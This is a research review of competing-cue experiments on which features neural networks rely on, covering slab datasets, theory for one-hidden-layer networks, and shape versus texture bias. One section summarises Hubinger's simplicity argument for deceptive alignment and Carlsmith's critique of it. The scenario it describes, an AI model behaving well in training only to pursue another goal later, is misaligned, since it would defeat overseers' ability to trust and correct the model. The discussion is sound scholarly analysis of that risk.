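# Which kind of simplicity predicts the cue a neural network relies on: evidence from competing-cue experiments

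## Competing-cue experiments and the rival measures of simplicity

A competing-cue experiment tests which input feature a trained neural network uses when several would have worked equally well in training. A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, called weights. Training runs the program on labelled examples and adjusts the weights, usually by gradient descent (small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error), until the outputs match the labels. More than one rule usually fits the examples. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a network can label all of them correctly by detecting either cows or grass.

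A cue is any feature of the input from which one can predict the training labels. The term is neutral, and it covers what researchers in different fields call shortcuts, heuristics or spurious features. Networks strongly and repeatably prefer some cues to others, and the usual explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency of training to arrive at simple functions. The weak point of this explanation is the word "simple". Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) wrote in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that the notion "remains vague" and proposed a precise one. Others proposed different ones, and Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, still found "no consensus" on the definition.

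### The design

Suppose a training set contains red circles, all labelled A, and blue squares, all labelled B, so that colour and shape each predict every label. A red square is then a conflict test, an input for which the two cues predict different labels. If the trained network labels the red square A, it relied on colour. If it outputs B, it seems to have relied on shape.

Testing a network on one kind of conflicting object is not enough to identify its rule. Two colours and two shapes make four kinds of object, and if the training set contains only red circles, labelled A, and blue squares, labelled B, four rules fit it perfectly. The network might output A for anything red, for anything round, only for things that are both, or for anything that is either. On a red square, the shape rule and the "both" rule give the same output, B. Only a blue circle separates them, since the shape rule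 gives A and the "both" rule gives B.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, based their language experiments on this fourfold division. Their basic training set contained sentences with both cues and sentences with neither, and they measured errors separately on sentences with only one cue. They then added some one-cue sentences, correctly labeled, to the training set. These are disambiguating examples, because the cues disagree and the label follows only one of them. By varying the share of these examples from none to half of the training set, an experimenter can find out which cue a network uses without such evidence and how much evidence it takes to make it stop relying on that cue.

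Reliance is the extent to which a trained network's outputs depend on a given cue. Conflict tests and shuffling are two ways to measure it. To shuffle a cue, Shah and colleagues replaced its value in each test input with one drawn at random from the other inputs, so that it no longer carried any information about the label. If accuracy in a two-class task then falls to 50 per cent, while shuffling all the other cues leaves accuracy unchanged, the network depends on that cue alone. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, used both methods on images of coloured digits. They tested networks on sets in which the label went with a single cue, and measured how far accuracy fell after one cue was shuffled. Unlike a conflict test, which forces a choice between cues, shuffling can reveal that a network uses two at once.

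A network relies on a cue only if the cue influences its outputs. A cue can be perfectly readable in the network's internal activations (the numbers its units compute for a given input) and still have no influence on the answer. Lovering and colleagues took up this problem because studies of internal activations kept finding rich grammatical information in language models, while studies of behaviour kept finding models that ignored it.

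### The argument about learned goals

Much of the interest in these experiments comes from an argument about which goals a trained AI system would end up with. A goal can also be a cue. If the coin in a game is always at the right-hand edge of the screen during training, an agent can earn full reward either by seeking the coin or by going right. "Go right" is then a proxy goal, which earns reward in training like the intended goal but leads to different behavior elsewhere.

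One of the fullest statements of the argument is *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), a talk by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. In its opening example, a network is trained on blue shapes of one form and red shapes of another. When the colours are swapped, the network always follows colour, because colour is simpler and easier for gradient descent to implement. Hubinger then applies the same reasoning to goals. He treats a capable system as a world model, a planning procedure, and an objective that the planning serves. If training is demanding enough, every system that does well needs much the same world model and planner, so the candidates differ in complexity only through their objectives. A system with exactly its trainers' objective must store all of it. A system whose objective is "whatever the trainers want" must store a dependable way of identifying what that is. A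 deceptive system has some other long-term objective and behaves well in training only so that it can pursue that objective later, so it can use the simplest long-term objective there is. The complexity of this objective stays fixed, while that of the other two grows with the intricacy of the trainers' aims. For complex enough aims, the deceptive system is therefore the simplest, and a training process that favours simplicity will favour it. Hubinger says that the biases of training are poorly understood, presents this as one of two scenarios, and concedes that a bias towards fast computation would count against the deceptive system.

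Hubinger first describes simplicity as the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm in the weights, then as the number of bits it takes to "aim" at a model in the space of all models, and then approximates it by counting how many models of each kind there are. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who examined the argument at length in *Simplicity arguments for scheming* (2023), calls such discussions "problematically vague" and distinguishes several senses. Re-writing simplicity is measured by the length of the algorithm in some programming language, and parameter simplicity by the number of weights the network uses for it. Trivial simplicity is high prior probability under another name. A hypothesis with a prior of one half takes one bit to encode, and it is a tautology to say that training favours hypotheses that are simple in this sense.

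Carlsmith also doubts that the advantage is large. Any capable system must already represent ideas such as honesty or reward in its world model, so a simpler goal saves only the extra parameters needed to point the planner at one idea instead of another. With 2⁵⁰ ideas to choose from, an efficient pointer takes about 50 bits on average. At one weight per bit, the saving is at most some 50 weights in a model that may have a trillion. The fuller report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), also questions whether a preference for simple beliefs would extend to goals. If training favours simple hypotheses because patterns in the world tend to be simple, it favours simple beliefs because they are more likely to be true. It is much less clear why it should also favour simple goals, since goals are not true or false.

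These arguments concern magnitudes and mechanisms, so a toy experiment with shapes will not settle them, but such experiments can test the premise. A network's reliance on colour rather than shape supports the argument about goals only if colour is simpler than shape in the sense the argument needs. Suppose, for example, that networks rely on whichever cue is easiest to decode from their random initial state. That result would support a claim about program length only if cues that are easier to decode also tend to require shorter programs.

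### Predictivity and availability

A network may rely on one cue over another simply because that cue predicts the labels better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes a cue's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is the fraction of training examples on which the cue gives the right label, or Pr(y = c(x)) for a cue c with values −1 and +1. Availability is how easily a network extracts and uses the cue, regardless of its predictivity.

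In their artificial data, each of two cues was a hidden number mixed into a 100-dimensional input. They raised a cue's availability by scaling up its signal and lowered it by passing the signal through layers of random nonlinear functions. To measure reliance, they calculated how closely the network's decisions followed each cue over a grid of 900 test points, took the difference between the two results, and subtracted the same difference for a statistically optimal classifier. The subtraction is needed because when both cues are right 90 per cent of the time and sometimes disagree, the optimal classifier uses both, so some reliance on either is no sign of bias.

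When both cues were 90 per cent predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When one cue's signal was 64 times stronger, networks gave it more weight than was optimal, even when it was right only 85 per cent of the time and the other cue was right 90 per cent of the time. Availability can therefore override predictivity, and an experimenter who lets both vary will not know which one produced the result. A fair comparison of simplicity measures must hold predictivity equal. If both cues are 100 per cent predictive, the labels provide no reason to prefer either, so any preference must come from the network, its training procedure or the way the input presents the cues.

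A second reason to hold predictivity equal across cues is that direct measures of availability tend to reflect predictivity too. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose as its correlation with the true label rose.

Calling a cue "available" does not yet explain why networks use it. If the only evidence that a cue is available is that networks use it, then "networks use the more available cue" is as empty as trivial simplicity. The measures below are best read as rival proposals for what makes a cue available, and an experimenter can compute each one before seeing which cue the network uses.

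### Measures that belong to the rule

Three of the measures make no reference to any network. They attach to the rule that turns an input into a label.

**Number of linear pieces.** A classifier's decision boundary is the surface separating the inputs it assigns to different classes. Shah and colleagues define a cue's complexity as the minimum number of flat pieces a boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that cue. If positive examples lie above zero on some axis and negative ones below, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate along the axis in k bands, the boundary needs k − 1 pieces. The definition is exact for artificial data like this but hard to apply elsewhere, as Paren remarks. When Shah and colleagues paired real images of handwritten digits with photographs of vehicles, they treated the digits as the simple cue by analogy with the artificial data.

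**Average sensitivity.** For rules on strings of N bits, the sensitivity of a rule f at a string x, written s(x, f), is the number of single bits whose flipping changes the output. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, give the standard definition of the average:

as(f) = (1 / 2ᴺ) · Σₓ s(x, f), summed over all 2ᴺ strings.

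A low value means that small changes to the input rarely matter. The value depends on how the input is encoded as bits, but not on the learner.

**Description length.** This is the number of bits needed to state the rule in a chosen code. Its idealised form is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the rule on a chosen universal computer U:

K(f) = min { length(p) : U running p computes f }.

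No procedure computes K in general. K also depends on U, or on the programming language, though switching languages changes every value by at most a fixed constant. Textbooks often ignore the constant. Carlsmith is not sure this is justified when comparing particular goals, and it is certainly not justified for small rules, because any rule on three bits fits in a table of eight entries, and a constant of a few dozen bits is much larger than any difference between such rules. A rule therefore has a description length only relative to a chosen language.

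### Measures that belong to a rule as a network sees it

**Linear decodability.** In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) froze a network and trained a single linear layer on its activations h(x) at some layer to predict the value of a cue, c(x). Decodability is the accuracy of this readout, Pr(argmax(W·h(x) + b) = c(x)), where W and b are its fitted weights. To predict which cue a network will rely on, one measures decodability before training, while the network's weights are still random. The same cue scores differently in different networks. Hermann and Lampinen tested two standard image-recognition networks on images of large letters made up of small ones. The readout identified the large letter with over 60 per cent accuracy from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet and about 25 per cent from an untrained ResNet-50, compared with 4.3 per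 cent for guessing.

**Prequential code length.** Imagine sending the labels of a dataset to someone who already has the inputs. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first label using the network's prediction for it, which costs few bits if the prediction was confident and right and many if it was confident and wrong. Both then train on that example and go on to the next. The total is

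L = −Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where pᵢ is the network trained on the first i − 1 examples. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, brought this old idea to deep networks, and the savings can be enormous: the labels of the MNIST digits shrank to 4.1 kilobits, about 2 per cent of their length without learning. In practice one retrains only at a series of growing dataset sizes and encodes the labels in blocks.

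Marty and colleagues measure the code length of a single rule by shuffling every other cue in the training data, training a network on the result, and computing the area between the loss curve and its final level. They need this figure for a two-part code, which adds the code length of the rule to that of the labels it fails to predict. On this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples, so the measure is close to the rival view that learning speed determines which cue the network relies on.

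This measure is a description length only if the learner counts as part of the code. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) shows that the prequential length plus the complexity of the learning algorithm is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data. The subtraction that isolates the trained model is harder to justify because, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out, the difference between two upper bounds is not itself an upper bound. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that a closely related quantity, the prequential regret, bounds the description length of the trained weights, but in a code built from the algorithm's own distribution over trained weights. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) acknowledges this dependence by describing information content as "relative to a learning algorithm". The same rule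 therefore gets a different number when the architecture or optimiser changes.

**Extractability.** This is how easily a probe (a small added classifier) can learn to read a cue from a network's representations. The prequential code measures it in bits, and fewer bits mean higher extractability. Voita and Titov (2020) proposed the measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* because a probe's accuracy doesn't show how much effort the probe needed to reach it. In one test, they trained probes on the lowest layer of the language model ELMo, one to recover parts of speech and another to recover tags assigned to words at random. Accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3 per cent against 93.7), since a large probe can memorise a word list, but the random tags also had the longer code (302 kilobits against 173). Lovering and colleagues applied the measure to competing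 cues by taking the ratio of their code lengths. They let the probe's training adjust the whole network, so their figure reflects how easily the cues can be learned starting from the pretrained network.

### Three rules on three bits

We can calculate every measure by hand for rules that take three-bit inputs. Three such rules are copying the first bit, outputting the majority value, and outputting the parity, which is 1 when the number of 1s is odd.

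Average sensitivity is the number of single-bit flips that change a function's output, averaged over all input strings. Copying changes its output only when the first bit flips, so every string has sensitivity 1. Parity changes with every flip, so every string has sensitivity 3. For majority, no single flip changes the output for 000 or 111, while two of the three flips change it for each of the other six strings, which gives an average of (6 × 2) / 8 = 1.5.

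The eight inputs can be drawn as the corners of a cube, and the boundary measured by how many planes it needs. Copying the first bit needs one plane, which cuts off the corners where that bit is 1. Majority also needs one, which cuts off the corners with at least two 1s. Parity needs at least three, which can be parallel planes between the corners with zero and one 1s, one and two 1s, and two and three 1s. Description length can be measured by how many times input bits appear in a formula made of "and", "or" and "not". Copying takes one appearance, majority takes five, as in (x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and (x₁ or x₂)), and parity takes ten.

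The other measures depend on the choice of network, and the simplest choice is to use none and apply a linear readout to the raw bits. This readout gets copying and majority entirely right. The best linear rule for parity gets six of the eight inputs right, but a readout trained in the usual way doesn't find it and stays at chance, because no single bit correlates with parity. With this readout as the learner, the prequential code length levels off after a few examples for copying or majority, but keeps growing by about one bit per label for parity. Extractability equals this code length, because the representation is the input itself.

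| Measure | Copy first bit | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Average sensitivity | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Description length (mentions of a bit, and/or/not) | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Linear decodability from raw bits | 100% | 100% | chance |
| Prequential code length and extractability (linear learner, raw bits) | levels off | levels off | keeps growing |

Some of the measures separate copying from majority and some do not, but none reverses the order. If a network trained on data that both copying and parity fit learned to copy, the result would agree with every row of the table. Paren expects this to be the normal case, with the measures "likely to be highly correlated" outside specially constructed functions. That is a reasonable guess, but Paren does not test it.

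The measures agree partly because of the choices behind the table. If the language of formulas includes "exclusive or", parity needs only three mentions of the input bits while majority still needs at least four, so parity now has the shorter formula. In Python, `sum(x)>1` computes majority and `sum(x)%2` computes parity, and the two expressions are the same length. If the raw bits are replaced with a hidden layer that contains a unit for parity, parity becomes as easy to decode as anything else. A learner that gives equal weight to all 256 rules on three bits needs exactly one bit to encode the output for each input it has not seen before, so copying, majority and parity each take eight bits in total.

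As N grows, the average sensitivity of copying the first bit stays at 1 while that of majority rises in proportion to √N, so by this measure copying should be ever more clearly the easier rule. But Kövér and colleagues prove that, for long enough inputs, a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) can learn a rule only if the rule also has strings on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Majority has exponentially many such strings but copying has none, so the theorem places copying, along with parity, among the rules that a transformer cannot learn at those lengths. Testing which measure predicts the network's choice therefore requires pairs of rules built so that the measures rank them differently.

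## Linear cues against nonlinear cues

Linearity is the easiest notion of simplicity to build into an experiment. A linear cue predicts the label with a single threshold, while a nonlinear cue may need several to predict it equally well. Shah and colleagues put both kinds into the same training data, and much of the later theory of simplicity bias builds on their results.

### The slab datasets

Each input is a list of numbers, usually 50, and each coordinate is a cue. On the linear coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1. On the other coordinates, called "slabs", the values fall into separate bands with alternating labels. A 5-slab coordinate has five bands: negative in the middle, positive on either side, and negative at the two ends. Separating the classes takes four thresholds on a 5-slab coordinate and six on a 7-slab coordinate.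 Every coordinate predicts the label perfectly by itself. Before training, the experimenters rotated the dataset at random, so that each cue was spread over all the input numbers.

They trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on these data and then shuffled either the simplest cue or all the others. The table gives a ranking score, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

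| Training data | Simplest cue | Other cues | Score with simplest cue shuffled | Score with all others shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and 5-slabs | linear | 5-slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| 5-slab and 7-slabs | 5-slab | 7-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digits joined to photographs | digit | photograph | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The networks relied only on the simplest cue. Shuffling the complex cues did not change even their numerical outputs, so a network's confidence did not drop when dozens of slab coordinates pointed to the other class. A network with 2,000 hidden units also relied only on the linear cue when the data contained one linear cue and 249 slabs.

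When the experimenters removed the linear coordinate, the same networks learned the slabs with 100 per cent accuracy from the same number of examples, so lack of capacity does not explain the result. The result also held with three optimisers, four activation functions, dropout, and starting weights scaled from a tenth to ten times their usual size.

When every coordinate was a 5-slab, separate training runs settled on different coordinates, depending on their random starting weights. This is expected if the number of pieces matters, because all the coordinates had the same number.

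For the image version, Shah and colleagues stacked an MNIST digit on top of a photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. One class paired the digit 0 with cars, and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks. Four standard image-recognition networks all relied on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when it had only the photographs. Other pairs of digits and objects gave the same result. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeated the test and found accuracy of about 48 per cent with the digits randomised and 99.9 per cent with the photographs randomised. The effect is solid but is weak evidence about linearity in particular, because digits and photographs also differ in contrast, background and variety.

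### A less predictive simple cue

Shah and colleagues then made the linear cue less predictive by moving 10 per cent of the examples into the gap between −0.1 and 0.1, where position is unrelated to the label. A single threshold gets half of these examples wrong, so the cue's predictivity fell to 95 per cent. The other 49 coordinates were 7-slabs with a predictivity of 100 per cent.

The networks still used the linear cue. Test accuracy was 94 to 95 per cent, and shuffling the linear coordinate reduced it to 50 per cent. These were the best results from a search over 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. Training accuracy was 98.4 to 99.9 per cent. The threshold misclassifies about 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples, and the networks evidently memorised most of these exceptions instead of learning any of the 49 cues that would have classified them all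 correctly.

Combining networks did not help either. In a version with half the examples in the gap, single networks reached 75 per cent accuracy, and so did groups of three, five and ten. Every member had learned the same cue, so they all failed on the same examples.

### Theory for one hidden layer

The available proofs cover networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues proved their result for a simplified dataset with one linear coordinate, one slab coordinate, and noise in the rest. The linear coordinate equals the label (+1 or −1). The slab coordinate is 0 for negative examples and randomly +1 or −1 for positive ones. After training, the weights on the linear coordinate are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab coordinate, where d is the number of coordinates. The slab weights barely change from their starting values.

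A much more general theorem comes from Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. Their data can have any number of coordinates, provided that the coordinates vary independently within each class. One coordinate, x₁, must separate the classes linearly, with positive examples at γ or above and negative examples at −γ or below. No other coordinate may do so, but the others must still be enough to classify the data perfectly. The network is infinitely wide and starts in the "rich" regime, in which training changes the hidden units substantially. If training converges, and some further technical conditions hold, the network ends up computing a function proportional to

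max(0, γx₁ + 1) − max(0, 1 − γx₁).

The learned classifier depends only on x₁, however many other cues there are. The proof uses an earlier result that such networks converge to the classifier with the largest margin. Margin here means the worst-case output for a fixed total size of weights, not the distance between the examples and the boundary. In the slab data, a classifier that averaged all d cues would keep its boundary at a distance from the examples proportional to √d, but the trained networks did not average the cues.

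The theorem requires γ to be at least 1, so the gap between the classes on the linear coordinate is at least 2. On every other coordinate, the negative examples include 0 and the positive ones include −1 and +1, so the gap is at most 1. The linear cue therefore also separates the classes more widely, which by itself could make it more available. A companion theorem for the "lazy" regime, in which the weights barely change, requires γ to be at least 7. The theorem by Shah and colleagues is narrower but does not have this weakness, since it holds even when the linear cue has a much smaller gap than the nonlinear one.

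Morwani and colleagues also looked for the effect in real images. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, froze it, and trained a network with one hidden layer on its 2,048 output features. On a two-class set of photographs, this network was 93 per cent accurate. When they kept a single direction in the feature space and took everything else from another image, accuracy was still 90 per cent. When they replaced only that direction, accuracy fell to chance. A second network trained without the direction still did well, so the first had ignored useful information. These results show that the first network relied on few directions, which is different from relying on a linear cue, although the two coincide in the theorem.

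The extension beyond linearly separable data, by Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, makes the difference plain. It assumes one hidden layer, very small starting weights, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) and a slightly smoothed activation function. Early in training the hidden units hardly affect each other, and each one turns towards a direction v that maximises the size of

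G(v) = (1/2n) · Σᵢ yᵢ · max(0, v·xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n training examples. G measures how closely the output of a unit pointing along v follows the labels. A few directions win, their number does not depend on how many units the network has, and the remaining units stay negligibly small.

In the simplified dataset of Shah and colleagues, a unit pointing along the linear coordinate has G = 1/4 and one pointing along the slab coordinate has G = 1/8. The linear cue wins because of its correlation with the labels, since G contains no measure of linearity.

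Tsoy and Konstantinov follow training to its end for only one family of datasets, in which positive examples cluster around two opposite points on one axis and negative examples around two opposite points on another. No single threshold separates these classes. The network ends up using exactly the four cluster directions. This result assumes that a four-unit network started near those directions converges to them, which Tsoy and Konstantinov support with simulations and partial arguments but do not prove.

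They also trained a ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of the digit and photograph task. A linear classifier fitted afterwards to the network's last layer identified the photographs with at most about 45 per cent accuracy, compared with around 90 per cent for a network trained on photographs alone. Between epochs 64 and 256, this accuracy fell by about 8 points with light regularisation of the classifier. Without regularisation it did not fall, but the classifier needed much larger weights, so the information about the photographs had apparently weakened but not disappeared.

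### A linear cue in an unfavourable direction

All these results treat the directions of the input space as interchangeable. Many architectures do not. Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, measure how strongly untrained networks respond to each direction. They compute

M = E[∇ₓf(x) · ∇ₓf(x)ᵀ],

where ∇ₓf is the gradient of the output with respect to the input and the average runs over random starting weights and random inputs. For a direction u of length 1, the number uᵀMu is the average squared response to a small movement along u. In a plain fully connected network it is the same for every u. Pooling layers, skip connections and self-attention make it very uneven.

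Their smallest example has three inputs, a convolution with two weights, a and b, and an average over the two positions of the convolution. The output is

f(x) = ½ · [a·x₁ + (a + b)·x₂ + b·x₃].

Suppose the label is the sign of x₁ − x₂ + x₃, and nothing else in the input correlates with it. This network cannot learn the label, even though one flat boundary separates the classes perfectly. Adding 1 to x₁, subtracting 1 from x₂ and adding 1 to x₃ changes the output by ½ · [a − (a + b) + b] = 0, whatever the weights are.

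Larger networks respond weakly to some directions rather than not at all, which makes a competing-cue experiment possible. Movahedi and colleagues built inputs with a linear cue along a direction u₁ and a nonlinear cue in a plane spanned by two other directions. In that plane, each class's examples lie on a circle of a different radius around the origin. They always chose the plane from directions of strong response, and moved u₁ step by step from strong directions to weak ones.

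With u₁ in a strong direction, the networks relied entirely on the linear cue and did no better than chance on the nonlinear one. As the response along u₁ weakened, they relied increasingly on the nonlinear cue, the circles, until they learned it in preference to the linear one. The experiment covered small image models (LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer) and a fully connected network, which has no weak directions.

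The number of linear pieces cannot explain this reversal. A linear cue stays linear when rotated, so this measure gives the same prediction at every step, while the network's choice changes. Linear decodability from the raw input also stays the same. Decodability from an untrained network's activations might change, since the averaged output in the three-input example contains no trace of the cue, but Movahedi and colleagues did not test it as a predictor.

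Linearity still matters when the cues lie in comparable directions. Another experiment used photographs relabelled according to a linear, quadratic or sinusoidal function of a single direction. Test accuracy fell for all three as the direction became less favourable, and it fell sooner for the more complex functions. The slab result survived random rotation even in convolutional networks because the rotation moved every cue to a random direction, which on average put the linear cue at no disadvantage. Linearity therefore predicts which cue a network relies on only when the architecture can detect the cues about equally well, and an experimenter has to check this for each network.

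### What else is simple about the linear cue

Even with the directions matched, the slab experiments do not show a preference for linearity as such. When 5-slabs competed with 7-slabs, neither cue was linear, and the networks still relied on the one with fewer pieces. A linear cue is at most the simplest case on a scale set by the number of pieces.

Other measures of simplicity rank the linear and slab cues in the same order. Each extra piece adds a threshold to the rule, so the cue with the fewest pieces also has the shortest description. It is very likely also the quickest to learn, and a rival account holds that this is the real reason networks rely on it. The slabs are symmetric about zero, so both classes have the same mean on every slab coordinate. For the 5-slabs and 7-slabs, Shah and colleagues also placed just enough examples in the outermost bands to give both classes the same variance.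 The classes therefore have the same average for every power of these coordinates below the fourth. The linear coordinate correlates with the label directly, and gradient descent can use it from the first step. This resembles the competition between majority and parity, where only majority correlates with single bits.

The noisy version separates two of these explanations. Under the description-length theory of Marty and colleagues, a learner should move from a simple cue to a complex one when it has enough data that the bits saved on labels exceed the extra bits needed to state the longer rule. In the noisy dataset, the linear cue leaves 10 per cent of 40,000 labels undetermined, and specifying them takes about 4,000 bits. A 7-slab rule determines every label and needs five more thresholds, which take 160 bits at a generous 32 bits each. The slab rule therefore gives a much shorter total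 in any ordinary description language, but the networks did not choose it.

A prequential code could still fit the result. Its length grows by about one bit for every example the network sees before it starts to find the slabs, which might add up to more than 4,000 bits. Shah and colleagues did not measure this length. If it is the explanation, the result favours prequential length over the length of the written rule.

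What a network has already learned also affects which cue it relies on. Shah and colleagues trained a network on 7-slabs alone until it classified them perfectly, then replaced a slab it was not using with a linear cue and continued training. The network came to rely on both. When they started instead from a mixture of slab-trained and random weights that was at least half random, the network came to rely only on the linear cue. That a network with a working rule picked up the linear cue at all suggests a strong bias towards it, though the small training error that remained may be why it did. *Representation biases* (2025) reports a related effect inside networks. Easy features normally take up more of the representation than hard ones, but training on the hard feature first narrows the gap. The number of pieces in each rule doesn't depend on what the network learned first, so a measure that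 predicts these outcomes must take the network's starting state into account.

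## Shape, texture and colour in image classifiers

Nobody can count the linear pieces of a cue in a photograph, so research on image classifiers mostly compares cues that people can name, such as shape, texture and colour. Its best-known result is that convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, rely more on texture than on shape. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, are among those who cite this as an example of networks relying on simpler features. But the experiment behind it measured which cue the networks relied on, not how simple either cue is.

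### Cue-conflict images

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made their conflict tests by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck, and 48 texture images, three for each category. Each texture image showed a patch of skin or fur or, for many manufactured objects, a mass of copies of the object. The researchers combined the photographs and textures into 1,280 images, including a cat with elephant skin.

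They gave the images to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. All four networks had classified every source image correctly. Each person saw an image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The usual summary of the answers is a shape score, often called "shape bias":

N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape and N_texture are the numbers of images classified by shape and by texture. Images that receive any other label do not count.

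People scored 95.9 per cent. AlexNet scored 42.9 per cent, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures reached a shape score of 81 per cent. Its top five predictions included the correct label for 82.6 per cent of ordinary photographs. By the same measure, a network trained on ordinary photographs scored only 16.4 per cent on the repainted ones.

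Neither shape score comes from a test in which shape and texture were known to predict the labels equally well. Repainting the photographs made texture useless as a cue, so the 81 per cent shows that the network can learn shape when texture doesn't help. The 22 per cent is hard to interpret because nobody knows how well shape and texture each predict the ImageNet labels. Texture, or at least local detail, seems to predict them very well. Geirhos and colleagues tested a variant of ResNet-50 that could combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five labels included the right one for 70.0 per cent of ordinary photographs, compared with 92.9 per cent for the unrestricted network. When the variant was trained and tested on repainted photographs, its score was 10.0 per cent.

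### The dispute over texture bias

If texture were the easier cue for these architectures, they should learn to classify by texture faster than by shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify images with conflicting cues by shape alone or by texture alone. Their cleanest test used Navon figures, which are large letters made up of small ones. The large letter served as the shape and the small letters as the texture, so both cues had the same 26 classes and differed only in scale. Both networks classified the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned it from fewer examples and with less training.

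"The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks" (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) traced the texture bias mainly to the training images. Standard ImageNet training uses random crops, which may cover as little as 8 per cent of a photograph. A crop that small often cuts off the object's outline but leaves its texture intact. Training on centre crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape score from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. Combining larger random crops, colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training raised it to 62.2 per cent, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent.

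Other changes mattered less. Replacing convolution with attention changed the score only slightly (20.2 per cent against 23.2). A network trained without labels, using SimCLR, scored 37.0 per cent, but one trained with labels on the same distorted images scored 40.4. The effective changes all plausibly act on predictivity, since tight crops make outlines less reliable, and blur and noise make fine texture less reliable.

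Later work found faults in the conflict images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer spreads the texture over both object and background, and carries over colours and bits of outline. They add that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, found that masking the background texture raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did.

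Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same shape score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. The score can therefore rise just because a network has become worse at recognising textures. When the researchers ran ResNets at progressively lower numerical precision, accuracy fell and the shape score rose.

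Burgert and colleagues dropped the forced choice and instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs. They measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 × 6 grid disrupted local shape as well. A smoothing filter that preserves edges weakened texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. The table gives the results as percentages of original accuracy.

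| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (trained to match images with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

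Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. The shuffling result is good evidence that texture alone is not enough for these networks, because the tiles keep their texture and the basic ResNet-50 still lost almost three quarters of its accuracy. Some of that loss may come from the artificial edges between tiles. The smoothing result is weaker evidence because, by their measurements, the filter left about half the texture in an image, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape, so the two losses in accuracy can't be compared directly. Comparisons between networks are safer, since every network saw the same images.

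The cue a network relied on also varied with the subject matter of its training images. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with the same recipe, those trained on everyday photographs relied most on shape, those trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

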